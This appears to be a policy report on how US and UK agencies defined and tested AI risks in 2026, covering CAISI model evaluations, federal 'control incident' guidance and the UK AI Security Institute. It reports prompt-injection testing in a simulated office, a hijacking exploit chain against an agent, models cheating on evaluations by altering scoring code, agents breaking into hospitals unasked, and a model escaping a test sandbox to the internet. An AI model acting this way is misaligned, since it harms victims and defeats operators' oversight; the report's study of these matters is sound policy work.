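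One research challenge is to build sandboxes, which are restricted environments, for agents that may be untrustworthy because of "internal misalignment". Another is to intervene while an agent is working, for example by withdrawing its tools when its behaviour departs from the operator's intent. A third is to design evaluations that predict real behaviour, because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and game the test. DARPA chose these problems after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

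AI Forge is strong evidence that a government can think in terms of national security without overlooking misalignment. Defence officials had their own reason to worry about it, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon or planning system that does not follow orders. They said research on the problem was underfunded because it brings companies no immediate profit.

But DARPA's responsibility in this programme is to find methods, not to manage the risk. It does not have to assess the agents that companies sell this year, plan for a failure or take responsibility if one happens. The programme's priorities also come from the military's own use of AI, much as Biden's memorandum had given national security agencies clear duties for the systems they ran themselves. DARPA hopes developers will adopt the resulting tools, which would benefit hospitals, but it has no duty to protect hospitals.

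### What the centre has measured

Between June 2025 and early December 2026, the centre published evaluations of at least six Chinese models or groups of models. Its joint security testing with OpenAI and its research post on models that cheat in tests are also relevant. The table sorts these eight pieces of public work by what the centre measured, and some appear in more than one row.

| What the centre measured | Count | Items |
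|---|---|---|
| Capability | At least 5 | DeepSeek models (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
| Security flaws or safeguards | At least 4 | DeepSeek models (2025), OpenAI's agent, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
| Foreign models | 6 | The five in the first row, and GLM-5.3 |
| Propensity to cause harm unasked | None identified | The post on cheating comes closest |

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models mostly compare them with other models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. NIST estimated in its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months.

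The security testing with OpenAI found two new vulnerabilities in the company's systems, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's engineers at first thought them useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique. An attacker could then have controlled the computer systems that an agent could reach during a session and impersonated the agent's user on other websites. The testing was useful for addressing the kind of attack in the second of the three hospital break-ins, where an attacker hijacks the agent.

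CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the usual method in detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The centre set out to measure the model's capabilities, security and safeguards.

The testers measured cyber capability using 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, they gave the model the vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and asked it to build the most powerful exploit it could. GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

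To test security, the centre ran GLM-5.2 as an office agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers hid instructions in this material and recorded whether the agent carried out an attacker's task. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system kept refining, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

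In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to build exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

A hospital supplier considering GLM-5.2 would learn from these tests how much the model could help a criminal and how easily a planted email could take it over, but not how often it exceeds its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Testers could turn the simulated workspace into a basic test of this tendency by replacing the planted instructions with a few forbidden shortcuts. That would need careful design, but much of the setup already exists.

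The centre has observed uninstructed behaviour in models but treated it as a measurement problem, because a score is misleading if the model found a way round the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, discusses models that exploit loopholes in a test to get a higher score. Other researchers had seen models alter the scoring code or look up the answers online. On one set of deliberately impossible tasks, some leading models cheated in most cases. NIST set aside models' willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as "a separate and important issue", though an agency responsible for misalignment would want to investigate it.

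Censorship testing complicates the classification. Asking a model about Chinese politics and checking whether the answer follows the party line measures a tendency, not a capability, so the centre was able and willing to measure how models tend to behave when the White House asked it to. But if the developer or its government wanted that tendency, the model is doing what its makers intended and is not misaligned.

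Published reports give an incomplete picture of the centre's testing because its agreements with companies let it share results confidentially. It may have run propensity tests on American models without publishing them. The limited evidence from the companies doesn't suggest extensive findings. The newsletter Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for three recent models credited several vulnerabilities to the British institute and none to the American centre.

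In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST reported that it beat GLM-5.2 on the exploit-building test. Its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to Lutnick (Khanna 2026), the same model got out of a testing environment during a third party's trial in August and reached the open internet. The July capability tests gave fair warning of what Kimi K3 could do for an attacker, but they were much less useful for judging how readily it would leave a sandbox on its own.

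### Money and the chain of command

Congress gives the centre about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer put the total for 2026 at about $15 million, because the centre was also spending half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. With this money it has to evaluate American and foreign models, write guidelines, follow international competition and chair a testing taskforce. The taskforce includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

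The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the centre's acting director, and it still had no permanent head in November.

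The Commerce Department was formally responsible for the centre, but White House officials gained more and more practical authority over it. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with Commerce.

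On 2 June 2026 Trump had also given the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). NIST is consulted through the Commerce Secretary, and the order doesn't mention the centre by name.

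Whether a model is covered under Trump's order depends only on its cyber capabilities. Biden's definition of a dual-use model included the evasion of human control, but a model that evades control and has only modest hacking skills would fall outside Trump's definition. Under Trump's order, the Attorney General must also prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer illegally, or who employs AI agents to take data for criminal purposes. This covers a criminal who orders an attack on a hospital, but not a billing company whose agent broke in unasked, unless prosecutors could show that the company was itself committing a crime.

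A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. Burke's claim in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after the reported pause, and its list of the centre's publications includes later reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as well as incident guidance that the centre helped to write. Reports on Chinese models therefore continued, but any findings on American models are not public.

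The centre also had little influence over the government's largest decisions about models in 2026. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain the public process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models. Officials made these decisions without a published list of the risks that would justify them.

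In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the White House addressed loss of control more directly, but again outside the centre. On the 29th it presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord left developers to watch for loss of control themselves. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November ABC News reported no official plan for monitoring whether they complied.

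Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump also made the administration's AI czar. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. It can coordinate agencies, but creating it gave none of them a new legal duty to deal with a misaligned system.

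### How much the list explains

The September order changed the government's term for AI but not the legal definition. NIST retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* the next day, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks stayed the same. On the centre's page, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in Lutnick's text of June 2025 but kept "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". By then several agents had acted without instruction outside the laboratory, so there was a strong case for counting misalignment as a demonstrable risk. Nobody revised the list, but the centre worked on incident guidance anyway, so events had evidently expanded its work.

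Other events also suggest that the list was not the main cause. The centre had already concentrated on misuse under Biden, before Lutnick issued the new list. In two later cases, naming a task explicitly did not secure the work for the centre. Cybersecurity was on its list before and after June 2026, yet Trump gave the classified cyber benchmark to the NSA and the Treasury. The Action Plan asked the centre to study censorship in Chinese models, which it did in September 2025, but by August 2026, Khanna wrote, it had reportedly stopped publishing such results, although the plan's text had not changed. The plan did say to publish "as appropriate", so officials could argue that they were still following it.

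A shortage of money and staff, the obvious alternative explanation, accounts well for how little the centre publishes and for its weak position in disputes with richer agencies, but less well for how it used the resources it had. The centre ran six evaluations of Chinese models and built its own simulated office to test hijacking. It also had expertise in misalignment, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Staff choosing between tasks could cite a written instruction to compare Chinese models with American ones, but had no equivalent instruction to measure what American AI agents do unasked.

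The list also affected the centre's access to companies. In 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A mandate that shapes contracts can influence for years what testers can examine, though these terms may still permit propensity tests. The Commerce Department later removed the section describing the new agreements from its website without explanation.

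Politics best explains who made decisions, who led the centre and what it could publish. The list probably mattered more within the narrow range of decisions left to the centre, where the small staff used it to choose which tests to run first. The Action Plan and strong political interest in China also influenced that choice, and the evidence is not enough to fully separate their effects from that of the list's wording.

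There is a serious argument that dropping autonomy was worthwhile because it helped the centre survive. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and could have abolished the Institute too. A centre that tests for hackers, biological weapons and Chinese competition was easier for his administration to keep than one associated with "safety". Budd (2026), a Republican senator, defended the centre on those grounds in a June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross. He praised its work on the weaknesses of Chinese models and asked them to let it continue alongside the NSA and publish where possible. Some people also told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would raise its budget and write it into law. On this view, a centre that survives with skilled staff can still add propensity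 tests later.

It is plausible that changing its name and risk list helped the centre survive, though nobody can know what Trump would have done if it had kept the old ones. The funding had not arrived by November 2026. The security mandate also put the centre in competition with agencies that have more staff, classified information and political influence, such as the NSA. It would have had no named rival on autonomy, so it would have been harder to replace.

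## How US agencies defined an AI incident in 2026

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on what organisations should do when an AI system causes or is affected by an incident. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The workshop responded to the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had asked NIST and the centre to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams, who investigate break-ins and failures and restore systems afterwards. The plan's stated reason was to limit damage "if systems fail", so NIST could also consider incidents other than attacks.

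In May, NIST officials proposed an AI incident scheme that put accidents and misuse in the same category. In October, the centre, the NSA and CISA issued a definition of an AI incident that covers only actions nobody ordered.

### Misuse and malfunction in one category

M S Raunak of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Peter Cihon of the centre proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management* (2026), the slides that opened the workshop. In the category "AI Under Attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, which is the "object" of the incident. Examples include stealing a model, tampering with its training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the system treats as an instruction.

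The other category, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system whose own security has not been compromised. In this category, the AI system is the "subject". Examples of misuse include a criminal using a model to help create a bioweapon and a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Examples of malfunction include hallucinations, failures in critical infrastructure, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task.

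The category listed misuse and malfunction in separate bullet points but combined them under one working definition, an incident in which "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm". Reward hacking and help with bioweapons belong together in this category only because both can cause harm and neither requires anyone to break into the AI system.

The boundary between the two categories therefore depends little on intent. A criminal who hijacks a billing company's agent has attacked an AI system, while a criminal who gives the same order to his own agent has misused one. Raunak and Cihon's scheme separates these two cases and groups the second with an agent that causes harm without anyone ordering it to. This has some logic, because after a hijacking the agent's operator is also a victim and has a system to secure. In the other two cases, the agent's defences held or were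 never tested, and the harm fell on someone else.

Raunak and Cihon planned two workstreams to match:

1. Updates to existing cybersecurity guidance, to cover attacks on AI.
2. New recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety".

The cybersecurity workstream already had a guide to build on, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61) by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which NIST had revised in April 2025. It also had a definition, which NIST shared with a CISA playbook on AI security. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that an AI system can play several roles in an incident. The shared definition covers an AI system that is the "victim or target" but not one that helps an attacker write more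 convincing phishing messages.

For misuse and malfunction, there was no earlier guide to revise and no definition borrowed from another agency. The emphasis on national security would also have favoured misuse over malfunction. An official with time for only one set of recommendations could easily justify starting with bioweapons. Reward hacking would have been harder to present as a matter of public safety in May 2026, since most of the evidence came from laboratories.

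NIST published its findings from the workshop as Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November. The report settled little about responsibilities. NIST's summary lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as an area for future work, but that item does not mention dividing the work among government agencies. Other areas include updating SP 800-61, helping model developers prepare for incidents, and improving how organisations collect evidence and share information.

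NIST also kept the combined category. The November summary refers to attacks on AI systems and to "harms that arise from misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". It lists "unintended actions" separately, which the May slides had not done, but still groups them with misuse.

### What counts as a control incident

By November, however, another definition was in use. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, defined an "SI control incident", where "SI" was the new federal term for AI. The centre represented NIST in writing it. That summer, several leading AI companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations.

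In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using an agent, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

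An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote gives two examples of instructed actions: those that result from prompt injection, and those of a model in which someone deliberately planted a backdoor. The billing company did not tell its hijacked agent to break in, but the attacker did, so the break-in is not a control incident.

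Under the footnote, such actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, which is slightly weaker than excluding them altogether. Suppose an attacker uses planted text to ask the billing agent for one patient's address, and the agent then copies the whole database and deletes the logs. The attacker instructed the first step, but arguably not the rest. Investigators would have to decide how much of the agent's conduct the attacker had ordered.

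Some instructions come from neither an operator nor an adversary. For example, the hospital's technicians might have left an old note online that recommends skipping the login page when it is slow. If the billing agent reads the note and follows it, it has technically acted without instructions. That classification seems sensible, because nobody meant any harm and the fault lies in the agent's tendency to obey stray text.

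The word "implicit" also matters because the billing company probably never wrote a rule against breaking into hospitals, and the login page belonged to the hospital, not the company. If the definition covered only explicit policies, the company could say that its agent had broken none of the limits the operator had set. Including implicit policies lets investigators treat "collect overdue invoices" as a task that obviously excludes breaking in.

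A second footnote compares control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. One event can be both. When the billing agent breaks in unasked, it is the source and the hospital's records are the target. But an agent that makes a payment or moves machinery without permission can cause a control incident that is not a cybersecurity incident.

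Raunak and Cihon had made a similar distinction in May between AI as object and AI as subject. The October definition also depended on who gave the instruction, which excluded misuse and much of what they had called malfunction. A chatbot that invents a legal case or flatters a user's delusions has malfunctioned, but it usually hasn't compromised its operator's limits on the task or on oversight. Those failures remain under the older heading, so the October definition separated out only part of the combined category.

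To classify an event as a control incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and whether anyone told it to, but not what aim it was pursuing. A control incident therefore need not involve misalignment, since an ordinary software bug could also send an agent past its limits. It also need not involve loss of control, since the operator may stop the agent at once. Officials can apply this definition more easily than one based on a system's aims or on whether people can ever regain control. It is less clear how bad an incident must be to count as "significant", and the agencies left severity scores to future work.

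### Three causes, two schemes

The break-in at the hospital leads to different guidance depending on its cause.

A criminal who orders an AI agent to break into a system is misusing it, and under the May scheme the new recommendations on misuse and malfunction would have guided the response. The October definition doesn't count the break-in as a control incident, because an operator instructed the agent, but other federal advice already covers it. Zurier (2026) reported in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA issued an alert on 30 November about ready-made tools that let attackers use AI agents. CISA found that the tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions without changing the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. The next day the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant partly to get reports of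 intrusions to responders faster. The FBI is the obvious investigator for a hospital attacked this way.

If an attacker tricks the billing company's agent, the event counts as an attack on AI under the May scheme and falls under the updated version of SP 800-61. The October definition excludes it. In the meantime, the company can use the existing SP 800-61 and CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA describes as guidance for AI companies and their customers on voluntarily sharing security information with the agency.

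The May scheme classifies a break-in by an AI agent as a malfunction if nobody told it to break in, and covers such events in the same set of planned recommendations as help with bioweapons. In October, these events were reclassified as control incidents and covered in a separate document.

| Cause of the break-in | May 2026 proposal | October 2026 definition | Guidance available by December | Agencies behind the guidance |
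|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal ordered it | Misuse or malfunction | Not a control incident | Alert on attackers' AI tools; Countershift | CISA; FBI |
| An attacker tricked the agent | Attack on AI | Not a control incident | SP 800-61; AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook | NIST; CISA |
| Nobody told the agent to | Misuse or malfunction | Control incident | *Key Practices* | The centre, the NSA and CISA |

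The May scheme groups the break-in that someone ordered with the one that no one ordered. The October definition leaves the two break-ins that had a human culprit to ordinary cybersecurity and treats the one that had no human culprit separately.

The new guidance fits the billing company less well than the table implies. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added that the practices "may also apply" to those that deploy them. The billing company only deploys an agent, and the hospital does none of these things. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for outsiders to report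 incidents. Both measures help a victim who can identify the agent's developer, but a hospital that sees only strange traffic from an unfamiliar address may not know which company to contact.

### Who has to notify whom

The October document ends with three reporting practices: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being instructed to, its developer should therefore contact the hospital, the government and eventually the public. But "government" could mean several agencies. The centre, the NSA and CISA all helped write the guidance, and the FBI investigates computer intrusions.

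NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body. The heading "Notify Government" resembles incident reporting but doesn't designate a body to notify. A named contact point would help developers send reports, but the practices are voluntary, so a developer could still decide not to send one. Voluntary advice to companies also cannot give the agency that receives a report a legal duty to investigate it.

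Ordinary cybersecurity rules impose firmer duties, which depend more on the damage than on its cause. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* quote a statutory definition of an incident as any unauthorised event that puts data or a computer system at risk, for example by exposing records, altering them or blocking access to them. The definition also covers violations of law or security policy, and it does not require an attacker. Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA of such incidents, so a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to report all three break-ins. The billing company's developer, whose model caused one of them, has no equivalent duty under these guidelines.

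Private owners of critical infrastructure may soon have to report incidents as well. A 2022 law will require them to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once CISA completes the implementing rule. CISA expected to finish in September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. This duty, too, would fall on the organisation that suffers the intrusion.

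CISA expanded its incident reporting form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A hospital could use those entries to describe a break-in that an AI system carried out without being told to, since bypassing a login page is the same technique whoever does it. But the entries don't record whether anyone ordered the break-in. If CISA counts incidents by technique alone, its figures won't separate uninstructed break-ins from other attacks, and whoever drafts the next risk list will find little sign of them. The claim that risk lists reinforce themselves predicts this sort of gap, although CISA could close it by adding a question about whether anyone gave the order.

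### What ownership the definition creates

The October guidance leaves most of a risk owner's assessing and planning to developers. It recommends that they set criteria and severity scores for control incidents, run drills, and work with independent auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. A company that followed all of these recommendations would have clear internal responsibility for its agents, but no rule requires it to follow any of them.

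The document's introduction lists three government authors without putting one in charge. All three have other priorities. The centre is small, and its official tasks still did not mention unintended behaviour. The NSA focuses mainly on foreign intelligence and national security systems. CISA already handles cyber incidents, so it would be the natural agency to receive reports, but its position was uncertain. Eleven days before the guidance came out, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

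The agencies also issued the guidance as "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and linked many of its practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That probably helped them publish quickly, and it put the document in front of security teams that already know the framework. But at an AI company, the people who could change an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions often work in training or alignment, and they have less reason to read a cybersecurity notice. The footnote on unauthorised payments and machinery shows that the agencies knew control incidents reach beyond cybersecurity.

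Under this definition, uninstructed action has a name, a document and three interested agencies, but no agency is responsible for it. This is still more than the May scheme offered. A developer can now ask whether an event was a control incident and expect federal officials to understand the question. If Congress or a regulator later wants to require reports, it can use the same definition.

The sequence suggests that events directed the agencies' work more than lists did. The centre's tasks stayed the same between May and October, but its definition of an incident changed considerably. The escapes happened in between, and the guidance closely fits them: its main audience is organisations that train or test agents, which is where the escapes happened. The incidents can't explain everything, because NIST had planned recommendations on malfunction before the summer. They more plausibly explain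 why uninstructed action got its own document, and why that document came out before NIST's report on the workshop.

### Should responders treat accidents and misuse together?

Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents differ from other incidents. The case for combining accidents and misuse is that AI incidents do not differ from others at first.

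A hospital that discovers missing records cannot know whether the cause was a criminal, a hijacked AI agent or an agent that exceeded its task. The evidence that would settle this is in the agent's instructions, which the billing company or the AI developer holds. Until someone produces it, the hospital has to respond the same way in every case: cut off the access that was used, preserve its logs, find out which records are gone and tell the patients. If it had to choose a category before calling for help, it would lose time and might choose wrongly.

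Separate channels would also give people a reason to mislabel incidents. A criminal could claim that his agent acted on its own. A company whose agent ignored its limits could say the agent was hijacked, which would make the company a victim. With a single reporting channel, neither claim would determine who investigates at the start.

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported that security experts think established cybersecurity controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger from AI agents. The October guidance partly supports this view because it builds explicitly on existing cybersecurity practice, though it also states that agents raise "novel considerations".

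Six national cyber agencies took a similar approach in May 2026, when their joint guidance on AI agents listed misaligned behaviour as a security risk. An organisation that follows this guidance would probably make its security team responsible for misalignment, along with hijacking and theft. One practical advantage is that most large organisations already have a security team, with a budget and someone on call, while few have anyone assigned to misalignment. In the same month, however, NIST officials were keeping malfunctions out of their own cybersecurity category. Government specialists evidently disagreed about whether an agent that misbehaves by itself is a security problem.

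Past incidents are a weaker argument for including accidents. Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, told the workshop about a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker (Brennen 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). A plan designed only for attacks on AI would therefore have missed most of the AI failures known at the time. But accidents may not outnumber misuse, because the slides' examples of intentional failure, such as poisoned data and stolen models, are attacks on AI systems, and a fraudster using a system that worked perfectly might not count. The incidents also date from 1988 to 2021, before companies widely used AI agents.

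The arguments against combining accidents with misuse become stronger after the initial emergency, because much of incident response assumes an opponent. CISA's (2025) draft update of the national plan for cyber incidents describes four lines of effort: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and affected entity response. Helping a hospital protect its systems makes sense after any break-in, but threat response and intelligence support are much less useful when there is no criminal group to trace, arrest or deter. None of the four headings refers to changing the AI model that caused the damage.

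RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultant's guide, makes the same objection to company plans. It argues that these plans are designed to stop a person who steals a password and moves through the network, whereas containing a model means correcting its behaviour. Neither the law nor NIST's definition requires a human adversary, so the criticism goes too far if it implies that either does. It is more convincing about responders' habits, since a team trained to expel intruders may block the billing agent's address, close the case and leave the same model running for a thousand other customers.

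When a model breaks into a system without being told to, the lasting remedy is largely training. Only the developer can find out why the model treats a login page as an obstacle to get round and then change that tendency, and the developer may need the details of the incident to do so. Developers also use training against misuse, teaching models to refuse criminal requests and ignore planted instructions. But misuse also involves an attacker whom the authorities can pursue. When no one instructed the break-in, they can act only on the model and the companies responsible for it.

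Combined statistics can hide a worsening problem. Suppose officials record 90 break-ins that people ordered AI systems to carry out and 10 that AI systems carried out without instruction. The police then arrest a large criminal group, and the next year officials record 45 ordered break-ins and 20 uninstructed ones. An agency could reasonably report progress because the combined total fell by 35%, even though the number of uninstructed break-ins doubled.

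The two sets of arguments mostly concern different stages of an incident. Victims first need one place to report an intrusion and one set of first steps, whatever the cause. Investigators then need to establish the cause, record it separately and send uninstructed cases to someone who can demand changes to the model. Existing cybersecurity agencies can handle the first stage reasonably well. The October definition provides a label for the second, but the developer would usually apply it, because the developer or its customer holds the agent's instructions and logs. An outside auditor could check the label if the company had hired one, as the guidance recommends. The guidance would not give the hospital a right to see the evidence.

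## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain changed the name and stated priorities of its AI testing institute in February 2025, four months before the US Commerce Department did the same to its own. Both governments removed "safety" from the name and announced lists that included cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats but not loss of control. The British institute still expanded its work on misalignment, which suggests that such a list does not decide what an agency works on.

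### Three headings in 2023

In October 2023, a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a detailed list of advanced AI risks in its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. The paper has separate headings for societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms include bias, labour market disruption and a decline in the quality of public information. Misuse includes dangerous science, cyberattacks and disinformation. False information therefore falls under societal harms or misuse, depending on whether someone is spreading it on purpose.

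The government described two routes to loss of control. People might hand over more and more control to misaligned systems, or future systems might actively reduce human control. A LessWrong post, *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, quotes the government as saying that a catastrophe would require AI systems to have some control over something with significant impacts, such as military or financial systems. The government called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" but still gave it a heading, whereas NIST left "speculative risks" out of its generative AI profile nine months later. The UK paper could be more inclusive because it was background reading for the summit, and the UK government (2023) stated that the paper did not represent government policy.

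The organisers kept only two of the three headings for the summit itself. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a focus on misuse and on loss of control over systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The organisers said they did not want to minimise wider societal risks, and pointed to work on other harms at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

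The Bletchley Declaration, endorsed at the summit by the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, divided risks by intent in the same way. The signatories wrote that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration listed accidents alongside misuse, but it was not binding and made no national agency responsible for either.

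Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time as the summit but gave it a broader remit. According to a 2025 eWeek article, the institute's stated goal was to explore all the risks, from social harms to the most extreme possibilities, so its remit included bias, which had received little attention at the summit.

### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change of name to "AI Security Institute" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve people misusing AI. The announcement did not mention loss of control or misalignment,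 although the words "such as" left room for other risks.

Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The government was inconsistent about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence he promised a renewed focus on protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But the associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told UKAuthority that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'" (*AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

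Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He repeated the examples from Munich but added a paragraph about future risks. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that the government must not ignore them.

The letter treated the omitted subjects differently from one another. Kyle said that another part of his department's work, including a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. He named no other body for risks from the models themselves, and he raised those risks while describing the institute's work, so its staff could reasonably assume that they were still responsible for them. It would have been harder to conclude this from the press release alone.

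### What the institute did next

On 11 March, less than four weeks after the Munich speech, the institute published its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In April it released a paper on evaluating control measures for AI agents, meaning safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access that are meant to prevent harm even if an agent is misaligned. Its research agenda, published on 6 May, included autonomous systems among the risks to study, and control and alignment among the solutions to develop.

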